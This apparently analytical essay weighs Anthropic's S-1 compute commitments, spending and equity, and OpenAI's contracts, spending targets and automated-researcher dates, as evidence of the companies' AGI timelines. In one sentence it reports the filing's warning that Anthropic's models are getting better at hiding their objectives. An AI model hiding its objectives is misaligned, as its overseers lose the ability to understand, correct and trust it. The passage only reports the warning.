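Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $417 billion for capacity that starts in 2026 and 2027, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud contracts, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. The $750 billion probably includes the $125.2 billion of five-year leases that Forlini lists separately and the $150 billion at the top of her range for later capacity, because adding these to the cloud contracts gives about $750 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the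 numbers*, counted $630 billion in seven service agreements and equipment leases.

A week later, Anthropic gave its own total, $900.9 billion, in the November 10 amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Date | Total | What it counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 26 | $542–567 billion | Capacity starting in 2026–2027 and in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
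| October 26 | $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts alone, or with chip leases | Kahn |
| October 27 | $630 billion | Seven service agreements and equipment leases | Tully |
| October 28 | About $800 billion | A rounded total for all computing commitments | Mowshowitz |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases signed by September 30 or afterward | Rijo |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same categories, updated | EconoTimes |

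The reported total of Anthropic's commitments rose by more than $300 billion in two weeks, probably mostly because the later figure included more of its existing commitments. Some of the increase was new, such as $6.8 billion more for Google's cloud.

Anthropic reached its large agreements with Google, Amazon and SpaceX in 2026, so the date Forlini gives for the signing of the $417 billion of contracts, December 31, 2025, is more likely an accounting cutoff. If Anthropic had signed them that day, Amodei's plea of caution in February would look odd.

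The $900.9 billion figure excludes agreements with no fixed price. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected to pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion under these agreements, depending on how much capacity suppliers deliver and when.

### How much Anthropic could cancel

Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of the $630 billion he counts, or $441 billion. The November figures allow a fuller estimate. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion came from agreements that carried termination rights or depended on conditions not yet met. Anthropic apparently has to pay the remaining $681.6 billion, or 76 percent, whatever happens to demand. That includes at least $121.3 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, which Anthropic owes, with some exceptions, even if the machines sit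 idle.

Anthropic could not simply decide not to pay the other $213.8 billion. Whether it owes the money depends on conditions that include a supplier's ability to raise money, find a site and obtain permits. If a supplier fails, Anthropic avoids the bill but loses the machines, so such a clause is no sign that Anthropic was hedging its forecast. The exit clauses cover 6 percent of the payments due in the first twelve months and about a quarter of the later ones.

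Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come in June, and that most of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Its computing commitments in November were more than 80 times that amount. One would expect a leader who thinks AGI is close to buy this far ahead of signed customers, but a thriving company with no view on AGI would also have few long contracts if, like Anthropic's, its business customers mostly paid by usage. Anthropic was also already taking in $17 billion a quarter.

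### When the payments fall due

Half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030.

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The first two rows add up to the $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to incur before December 31, 2030. The figure for 2031 to 2045 is an average, and the annual amounts decline over that period because some agreements end well before others. Amazon's agreement, for example, covers about a decade.

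Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. The $70.7 billion due in the year from October is about three times that pace. It also slightly exceeds Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion, so the company needs to keep growing to pay for machines it has already reserved.

The $131 billion Anthropic held in October and the $117.6 billion from the share sale total almost $250 billion before fees, which would cover more than half of the payments due by the end of 2030. This gives the company much more room for error than it had in February, when Amodei was worried about mistiming demand by a year.

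In December 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic sized its purchases to a pessimistic scenario, near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, according to EconoTimes. If it still followed that rule in November, its leaders thought they had roughly a 90 percent chance of being able to pay $117 billion a year in the late 2020s. That suggests confidence in the business, though not necessarily in AGI. In the second quarter Anthropic took in about $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, spending $117 billion a year on computing would correspond to annual revenue of about $244 billion, or 3.6 times the third-quarter pace. A very successful software company might hope to reach that by 2030. With the tenfold growth Amodei described in February, Anthropic's annual revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

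However, the schedule includes only contracts that Anthropic had signed by early November, and the company will certainly sign more. Because the schedule shows only the minimum the company plans, it can rule out that Anthropic expects very low demand, but not that it expects very high demand.

### Whether 20-year contracts contradict a two-year forecast

Some of Anthropic's contracts last 20 years. Contracts that long can be consistent with its chief executive's forecast of a "country of geniuses" within one to two years, even though few people who expect the economy to change beyond recognition by 2028 would make plans for 2045. If a data center can do the work of millions of experts, computing power becomes far more valuable, and a company that has fixed the price of that power for 20 years has a bargain.

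To test the reply with invented numbers, suppose Anthropic can rent a block of capacity for $10 billion a year, for either five years or 20. Its choice depends on what the block will be worth in years 6 to 20. Before AGI arrives, Anthropic could sublet the aging machines for only $4 billion a year, because newer ones do the same work more cheaply, so each extra year of the lease loses $6 billion. After AGI arrives, the block is worth $20 billion a year, so each extra year gains $10 billion.

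| When the leader expects AGI | Extra years before AGI | Extra years after AGI | Gain from the longer lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| In two years | 0 | 15 | $150 billion |
| In ten years | 5 | 10 | $70 billion |
| Never | 15 | 0 | −$90 billion |

With these numbers, the longer lease pays off for anyone who expects AGI within about 14 years, so a leader should sign it whether they expect AGI in two years or ten. A long lease is therefore consistent with an early forecast. The length of the contract is evidence about whether a leader expects AGI at all, but it is almost no evidence about when.

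Even that evidence is weaker if the invented prices are wrong. AGI might design much better chips. Old machines would then lose value faster, and a believer in AGI should avoid long leases. On the other hand, a site with a building and a grid connection may hold its value for decades whether or not AGI arrives. If Anthropic could sublet the block for $12 billion a year without AGI, even a complete skeptic would sign for 20 years.

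The length of a contract probably depends more on the type of asset than on anyone's forecast. Chips and related equipment make up around 80 percent of a data center's cost, Tully reports, and they age quickly. The $125.2 billion of leases in Forlini's account belong to Anthropic Direct, a program in which partners provide the site and power and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. These leases run for five years, which is close to the useful life of a chip. The longest contracts presumably cover assets that wear out more slowly.

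Suppliers also influence how long these commitments last. Anthropic tells investors that some of them must borrow to buy chips and build, and lenders prefer a tenant who has committed to many years of rent. A lab might accept a 20-year commitment because it could not get the building otherwise.

The premium Anthropic paid to get computing power quickly is better evidence of its leaders' AGI timelines than the length of its leases. Anthropic wrote in its amended filing that its $5.0 billion of short-term computing power in the third quarter cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. A leader who expects AGI soon would pay such a premium, while one who expects it in the 2030s could wait. But Anthropic was also turning away paying customers, which is reason enough to pay extra, so the premium is not clear evidence that its leaders expect AGI soon.

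### What Anthropic spent in 2026

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nearly all of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, it had to record a larger cost for the shares it would hand over. This cost involved no cash payment, so the loss doesn't measure what its leaders chose to spend.

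Operating costs are more useful. Calculated from the revenue and operating results that Rijo reports, they were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, more than the $17.0 billion for the entire first half. The third-quarter figure includes the $5.0 billion of short-term computing power and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

| Item | Period in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
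| Revenue | First nine months | $33.2 billion |
| All operating costs | First nine months | $34.5 billion |
| Computing power to serve customers | First half | $2.4 billion |
| Computing power for research and development | First half | $7.3 billion to $9.7 billion, but see below |
| Stock-based compensation | First half | At most about $2.3 billion |
| Capital spending | First half | $0.48 billion |

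Kahn reports $9.7 billion for research on top of the $2.4 billion for customers, a total of $12.1 billion. If $5.6 billion of that fell in the second quarter, the first quarter's computing bill would be $6.5 billion, which is impossible because Anthropic's total operating costs that quarter were $6.4 billion. The $9.7 billion may instead cover all computing, which would leave $7.3 billion for research. It may also include researchers' salaries, which would make the amount for computing less certain.

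On the first of these readings, research took about 75 percent of Anthropic's computing budget, well above the half in Amodei's February example and closer to what Patel would expect of a lab that thinks AGI is near. This is one of the better signs in the accounts that Anthropic believes AGI is near, because the company was short of machines and could have rented or sold that capacity to impatient customers. But it is not decisive, because Anthropic lost ground in the third quarter partly because customers preferred rivals' models, and a lab that wants to keep its customers has to train better models however far away it thinks AGI is.

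Capital spending, the usual measure for big technology companies, is almost useless for judging Anthropic's expectations because the company rents nearly everything. That is the only reason its $482 million in six months is tiny beside the $130 billion or more that Meta plans to spend in the year. Tully reports that Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some data centers that others operate, so its capital spending should rise sharply even if its leaders' expectations stay the same.

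Anthropic spends much less on staff than on machines. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the cost at $107,000 per worker per month, or about $1.3 million a year. These figures are consistent with the 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September. If the $1.7 billion is for the third quarter, it was about a tenth of operating costs, a lower share than at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

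Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half, but Tully reports an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion, which excludes share-based pay and several other non-cash charges. The excluded charges therefore total about $2.3 billion, so the recorded expense for share-based pay can be no more than that. The true cost of the share awards may be higher, because private companies often grant shares that employees receive only after a listing, and they record no expense for those shares until then.

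### The employees' $270 billion

At the close of the first day's trading, Anthropic's employees held shares and options worth more than $270 billion. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the closing price of $97.17, the options were worth $170 billion and the other awards $107 billion.

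Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives $232 billion for the same group. Most of the difference comes from the share price, since the holdings Cameron lists are worth about $235 billion at the $83 offer price.

Dividing $270 billion among 5,300 employees gives about $51 million each, but early employees hold far more than recent ones. Cameron cites estimates that as many as 2,800 people have more than $10 million and that 600 have more than $100 million.

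Very little of this wealth is pay that Anthropic decided to give. US tax rules push private companies to set an option's exercise price at the share's estimated value on the day of the grant, so a share was worth roughly $2.91 when the average option was granted. An option cannot be worth more than the share it buys, so Anthropic's 1.8 billion options were worth at most $5.2 billion when it granted them. That is about $1 million per current employee, and 3 percent of what the options were worth on November 19. The rest came from investors bidding up the shares.

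The same calculation isn't possible for the other 1.1 billion awards without knowing when Anthropic granted them. Growing companies tend to switch from options to outright shares as their value rises, so many of these awards are probably recent. If so, Anthropic knowingly paid a larger part of the awards' $107 billion value.

A leader who expects AGI soon should be reluctant to pay in shares, and in hindsight Anthropic's options were very expensive. A share that it priced at $2.91 was worth 33 times as much on the first day of trading. But Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $1.16 billion, and it needed its cash for computing power, so it had few other ways to compete for researchers. Staff who accepted options instead of a bigger salary elsewhere were also betting on Anthropic's success, though not necessarily on AGI.

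Anthropic increased its share sale from the 801 million new shares it planned on November 17 to 1.1 billion. A leader who expects trillions of dollars in revenue within a few years should think $83 a share is cheap and sell as little as possible, unless the computing power that the money buys will gain even more value than the shares. A skeptic who thought the price was too high would also sell, and more willingly.

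Existing shareholders sold 24 million shares, worth about $2 billion, or 2 percent of the offering. Banks that run a listing usually limit such sales and make insiders wait months before selling more, so the small sale may not reflect confidence.

### How the filing describes timing and catastrophe

Amodei has talked mainly about the country of geniuses in public, but Anthropic's prospectus focuses more on an earlier milestone, "closing the loop", which means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

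Anthropic was more specific on November 2, when it wrote that its internal estimates "indicate that we may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold that triggers extra safety rules. This is at least as early as anything its leaders had forecast in public. In May, the co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote in June that Claude was producing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's new code. These statements are consistent, because faster research is a lower threshold than an AI that needs no human researchers, and both are short of a country of geniuses.

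The filing's language about money is more subdued. Anthropic wrote, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time," while Amodei has predicted trillions of dollars of revenue across the industry before 2030. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's growth could slow sharply and still produce revenue on that scale. Its revenue grew fourteenfold in the year to the first half of 2026, and if it tripled each year from now on, Anthropic alone would pass $1.8 trillion a year by late 2029.

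Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its admission that people within Anthropic share this concern. Anthropic also warned that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a disaster. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, but Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions the danger only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else.

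The law shapes what a company puts in a prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if the prospectus contains an important falsehood or leaves out an important fact, and they don't have to prove intent to deceive. Congress later gave listed companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings.

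A company that predicts AGI by 2028 invites lawsuits if 2028 passes without it, whereas warning of a disaster that never comes does it almost no harm. Lawyers therefore strike out bold forecasts and add every risk they can think of. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, written before the filing, included a mock warning that the company's products might bring about the collapse of civilization. A prospectus that is cautious about AGI and warns of extinction is thus poor evidence that leaders doubt their public dates or fear extinction.

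The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that the filing carries more weight than Anthropic's earlier warnings, because talk of existential risk had carried little risk for the company and even helped its brand, while risk factors are statements made under legal liability. This argument is weaker for statements about what might happen than for statements of fact, because a claim that AI "could" cause a catastrophe is nearly impossible to disprove in court. But if Anthropic says its internal estimates point to an imminent threshold, investors' lawyers could demand to see those estimates. The sentence Anthropic added on November 2 is therefore the best verbal evidence in the filing that its leaders privately expect rapid progress, even though the word "may" allows for them to be wrong about the timing.

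Securities law also limits what a company can say outside the prospectus while it prepares to sell shares, to keep it from stirring up demand before buyers have the full accounts. Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft under Rule 135, which allows little more than the bare facts of a planned sale. Amodei's essays of September and November, unlike his earlier ones, gave no date for powerful AI. He may have become less certain, but his lawyers would also have had good reason to remove a date during a share offering.

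## OpenAI's computing contracts and spending targets

In November 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was looking at about $1.4 trillion of computing commitments. By February 2026, OpenAI was giving investors a target of about $600 billion, and by the summer the target had risen again. If Altman's expectations about AGI determined OpenAI's budget, his predicted dates for AGI should have changed when the target did.

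OpenAI's accounts are less public than Anthropic's. It filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so most of the evidence comes from company announcements, leaked accounts and people who have seen its investor presentations.

### The deals since Stargate

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. Much of this money was not OpenAI's, since the shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and SoftBank took financial responsibility, according to Data Center Dynamics. In July 2025 OpenAI planned another 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity with Oracle and restated the $500 billion as a commitment to build 10 gigawatts.

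| Announced | Partner | Power | Value and years | Type of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Stargate | 10 GW | $500 billion over four years | Statement of intent by a joint company |
| March to September 2025 | CoreWeave | Not stated | Up to $22.4 billion | Cloud contracts with a ceiling |
| July 2025 | Oracle | 4.5 GW, later 6 GW in all | About $300 billion | Contract for data-center capacity |
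| September 2025 | Nvidia | At least 10 GW | Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion | Letter of intent |
| October 2025 | AMD | 6 GW | No total; first chips due in late 2026 | Staged chip purchases, with an option for OpenAI to buy AMD shares |
| October 2025 | Broadcom | 10 GW | No total; to the end of 2029 | Term sheet for chips that OpenAI designs |
| October 2025 | Microsoft | Not stated | $250 billion, no schedule | Cloud purchase commitment |
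| November 2025 | Amazon | 2 GW, added in 2026 | $38 billion over seven years, later $138 billion over eight | Cloud purchase commitment |

The rows can't be added up because they overlap. Oracle's capacity is part of Stargate, and the chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom go into buildings that Oracle, Microsoft and others run.

Nvidia's $100 billion was also funding for OpenAI rather than an expense. OpenAI (2025) said that Nvidia would invest it in stages, as each gigawatt of computing capacity came into use. By early 2026 the plan had shrunk to a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The original plan was a letter of intent, which is easy to abandon, and both companies carried on doing business.

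The cloud contracts are firmer, though how firm is hard to judge from outside. In *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 and 张 note that most of Oracle's 6 gigawatts is still in development and that OpenAI hasn't disclosed when it will spend the $250 billion at Microsoft. According to Mark Moerdler of the investment firm Bernstein, whose analysis 杨 (2026) reports in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, OpenAI generally owes money only as the capacity arrives, so a late or cancelled building also delays or cancels the bill. CoreWeave's $22.4 billion is a maximum, with no guarantee that OpenAI will spend it.

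When Altman gave his $1.4 trillion total, OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave came to about $610 billion, or 44 percent of it. Most of the rest must have come from the chip agreements, which gave OpenAI more ways to back out.

### How $1.4 trillion became $600 billion

Altman wrote of "commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years" in a post quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR* (Bort, 2025). On a livestream the week before, he had described the sum as the total cost of ownership of about 30 gigawatts. This broad measure may include costs that partners pay first and recover from OpenAI later.

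The February 2026 target covered a shorter period. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, reported that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. The figure rose to $750 billion in July, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A presentation that OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal gave a higher figure, $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that this figure was for "compute and infrastructure", which may be a wider category.

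| Date | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Eight years, to late 2033 | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $150 billion |
| July 2026, with infrastructure | $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |

OpenAI's spending total fell by 57 percent in February, from $1.4 trillion over eight years to $600 billion over five, but the yearly average fell by only 31 percent. Even that overstates the change, because OpenAI's spending is growing. If it spent $76 billion in the first year and 23 percent more in each year after that, it would spend $600 billion in the first five years and $1.4 trillion in eight. Both totals could therefore describe the same plan, with no cuts.

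OpenAI probably did cut some of its planned spending. Stan writes that it presented the $600 billion as a moderation, and Nvidia had just reduced its investment. Moerdler's estimate of OpenAI's disclosed contracts is also lower than Altman's figure. He puts them at $614 billion by 2030, and has annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. If OpenAI spent that much in 2032 and 2033 as well, the total to the end of 2033 would be about $1.17 trillion, $230 billion less than Altman's.

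OpenAI's spending targets to 2030 are higher than Moerdler's $614 billion. Between 18 and 28 percent of the planned spending, depending on which July figure is used, is not covered by a disclosed contract. OpenAI could drop that part without breaking an agreement.

### Revenue, losses and cash

A week before Altman's post, investor Brad Gerstner asked him on a podcast how a company with reported revenue of $13 billion a year could make $1.4 trillion in commitments. Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that" (Ma, 2025). This was true only of the pace of sales late in the year. OpenAI's audited revenue for all of 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to accounts that journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified.

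| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| All operating costs | $12.48 billion | $34.0 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, leads with a net loss of $38.5 billion, but that includes large accounting charges from OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, so the operating loss is the better guide, as it was for Anthropic. OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025, down from $3.37 in 2024. (Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*, gives $1.60 and $2.37, which are the losses per dollar of revenue.)

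OpenAI's sales and losses both grew quickly in 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost 50 percent more than in the second quarter. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion, while *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports $13.5 billion including stock-based pay. But according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below OpenAI's plan, and insiders blamed the shortfall on the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model.

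OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and in February forecast $25 billion for 2026. It began the year with a little under $25 billion in cash, so it depends on new investors, who have become harder to find. OpenAI lowered the goal of its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by November 6, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Dina adds that the main rating agencies haven't rated OpenAI's credit, which makes borrowing expensive.

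In the July presentation, OpenAI forecast revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. It has since told investors to expect $105 billion in 2027. If revenue then grew at a constant percentage rate to $350 billion in 2030, it would total about $880 billion from 2026 through 2030. Computing and infrastructure, at $856 billion, would take nearly all of that. OpenAI also forecast in the presentation that it would burn $278 billion in cash over those years. Together, the revenue and that cash would leave roughly $300 billion after computing and infrastructure for staff, marketing and everything else.

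The plan could therefore work, but only if revenue grows almost tenfold in four years. A 20 percent shortfall across the period, as large as the one in November, would cost OpenAI about $176 billion. That is far more than it has raised this autumn, though it could slow its purchases in response.

### Whether Altman's dates moved with the target

Altman gives dates less often than Amodei, and for different milestones. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which suggests the early 2030s. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He defined AGI roughly as AI that can do what very skilled people in important jobs do. OpenAI has also set a 2028 target for an automated AI researcher.

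Altman made a bolder forecast at a summit in New Delhi on February 19, 2026, saying that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He described a system that could eventually run a large company better than any executive, or do better research than the best scientists. He also said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside.

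Ghaffary's report of the $600 billion target appeared the next day. Altman had brought his date for superintelligence forward while OpenAI was presenting a lower spending figure. "Early versions" is a weaker claim than superintelligence, so his view may have changed less than his wording suggests. But nothing suggests that he had become more pessimistic, and the lower target doesn't show that he had privately stopped believing AGI would arrive soon.

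The simplest explanation for the fall in February is that OpenAI replaced an eight-year total with a five-year one, which is enough to account for the lower figure without any cut in its plans. The audience had also changed. Altman gave the $1.4 trillion figure to the public after months of announcing deals. OpenAI gave the $600 billion figure to investors, who worry about who will pay for large plans, while it was closing a funding round of more than $100 billion. The highest later figure, $856 billion, comes from a document for a computing deal, and suppliers like customers to have large plans.

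Financing probably explains why OpenAI wanted a smaller target then. *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the company missed several monthly revenue targets early in the year and that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, warned colleagues. Nvidia's change of plan had also removed up to $70 billion of expected investment. But a shortage of money can't explain why the target rose by a quarter in July.

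The third possibility is that OpenAI bases its budget on expected sales, regardless of what Altman expects of AGI. The figures fit this well. In February, OpenAI forecast revenue of at least $280 billion in 2030 and planned to spend $600 billion on computing, or $2.14 for each dollar of 2030 revenue. In July, it forecast $350 billion and planned to spend $750 billion, which is the same ratio. The exact match is partly luck, because OpenAI rounds these figures, and it disappears if the spending target is $856 billion instead. Even so, the revenue forecast and the $750 billion target both reflect an increase of a quarter since February. Hess attributes the increase to competition for computing power, which doesn't require OpenAI to expect AGI sooner.

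OpenAI's revenue forecast may already account for AGI, but if so, it assumes a modest effect on revenue. Altman expects data centers to hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028, and OpenAI plans to earn $350 billion in 2030. That is about 0.7 percent of the world's annual wages, which Patel put at more than $50 trillion. Slow adoption and price competition could explain some of this gap, and investors may punish a company for missing a forecast more than they reward it for a bold one. But the budget OpenAI shows to investors doesn't depend on Altman being right about 2028.

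The changes to OpenAI's spending total don't clearly show whether its leader expects AGI in two years or in ten, because a leader with either view could have relabelled the total in February and raised it with the sales forecast in July. If OpenAI lowers its target because revenue has stalled, and Altman doesn't change his predicted date for AGI, the case that sales determine the budget will be much stronger.

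### Conviction, supply and being too important to fail

The contracts show that OpenAI's leaders were willing to take a risk that Amodei refused. Unlike Amazon and Microsoft, OpenAI has no established cloud business that could use its spare machines. Moerdler counts $614 billion of OpenAI contracts to 2030, about 61 times the company's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic expects to owe $452 billion by then, about 27 times its own third-quarter revenue.

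OpenAI also spent more on research and development in 2025 than it earned. Of the $17.2 billion it paid Microsoft that year, it booked $10.6 billion as research and $6.0 billion as the cost of serving customers. In late 2025 it expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and a profit in 2030, according to *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025). Patel thought that Anthropic's plan to be profitable from 2028 seemed inconsistent with its forecast of AGI. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's plan to lose the most money in the year when superintelligence might appear is some evidence that Altman is sincere.

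The timing of the contracts, by contrast, counts against an early date, because a company that expects superintelligence in 2028 should pay heavily for capacity before then, and OpenAI's bills peak in 2031. Construction limits explain part of this, since nobody can build 30 gigawatts in two years, and late capacity, like a long lease, is compatible with an early date. The schedule fits equally well with a company that expects superintelligence in 2028 but couldn't get more capacity sooner, or with one planning for steady growth into the 2030s.

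Scarcity also gives OpenAI a reason to sign large contracts, whatever it believes about AGI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that supply meets only about 70 percent of demand, 鲍 and 张 report, and in September OpenAI still considered itself badly short of computing power. A buyer who expects to receive 70 percent of an order has to ask for 14 gigawatts to get about 10. Buyers in many industries inflate their orders during a shortage and cancel the excess later, which costs little if they owe nothing until the capacity arrives. OpenAI has also started to secure supply in costlier ways. It has promised $20 billion for a data center in Georgia as part of an effort to control more of its own sites, according to 东方财富网's *随着计算力度的提升 OpenAI计划云支出达到7500亿美元* (2026). That promise is stronger evidence that OpenAI wants the machines, but it does not show that OpenAI wants them for AGI.

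Some critics suspect that OpenAI is also trying to make itself too important to fail. A government might rescue it if enough suppliers, lenders and pension funds depend on its payments. Oracle already depends heavily on OpenAI. Their contract, at about $300 billion, equals almost half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog of signed orders, and Oracle plans to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders to keep building.

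In November 2025, Altman denied that OpenAI wanted government guarantees or bailouts for its data centers. He suggested that the government could build and own computing infrastructure, while the market decided which companies succeeded. The Decoder (2025) objects that loans or guarantees for the whole sector would still shift risk to the public, and that OpenAI would benefit most.

The objection shows that OpenAI could gain from a rescue, but not that it signed the contracts to get one. A company that only wanted scarce chips would also spread its orders over many suppliers and publicize them widely. Moerdler's analysis also makes seeking a rescue look less promising. He thinks the large cloud companies face limited risk from OpenAI's contracts in the near term. He worries instead about what happens to specialized suppliers if the shortage of computing power ends, because they borrow at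 high rates and need tenants continuously. CoreWeave is one of these suppliers, and a government would have less reason to rescue OpenAI to protect CoreWeave than to protect the whole cloud industry.

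## OpenAI's pay and its 2028 target for an automated researcher

In October 2025 OpenAI set dates for building AI that can do AI research, a narrower goal than superintelligence. Altman said on a livestream that it was "plausible" OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). At the time, OpenAI was paying its staff more in shares than any technology startup before it. Startup employees usually earn such shares over four years. On that schedule, a researcher who received a grant in January 2026 would not fully earn it until January 2030, almost two years after the March 2028 date.

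### How firm the dates are

Accounts of the livestream differ on how strongly OpenAI committed to these dates. Altman's "plausible" is the weakest version. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* describes OpenAI as "aiming" for an "automated AI research intern" and then a "true automated AI researcher". The Information wrote that OpenAI expects to have these systems, and credited the prediction to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A person can call something plausible and still think it will probably not happen, so the dates are goals more than forecasts. That weakens any contradiction with pay, because a company that may miss its goal has to keep the people it would then need.

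OpenAI described the 2028 system as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Such a system would not have to be AGI, since it could run experiments on language models without being able to practice law. Pachocki also said superintelligence could be less than a decade away, which is compatible with Altman's later talk of a couple of years but is a much weaker claim.

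### What OpenAI said when the first date arrived

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal, by its own definition and measurements. It defined an intern as an AI that can do clearly specified research work "under human direction", even work that would take a skilled person several days. It also reported "strong progress" toward the March 2028 goal.

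OpenAI reported that in mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI that works through a task by itself, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. Fortune (2026) misread this as more than three days of research output per human day, but an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

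Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of OpenAI's agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. When the company sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks, high-level planning made up only a minimal part of it.

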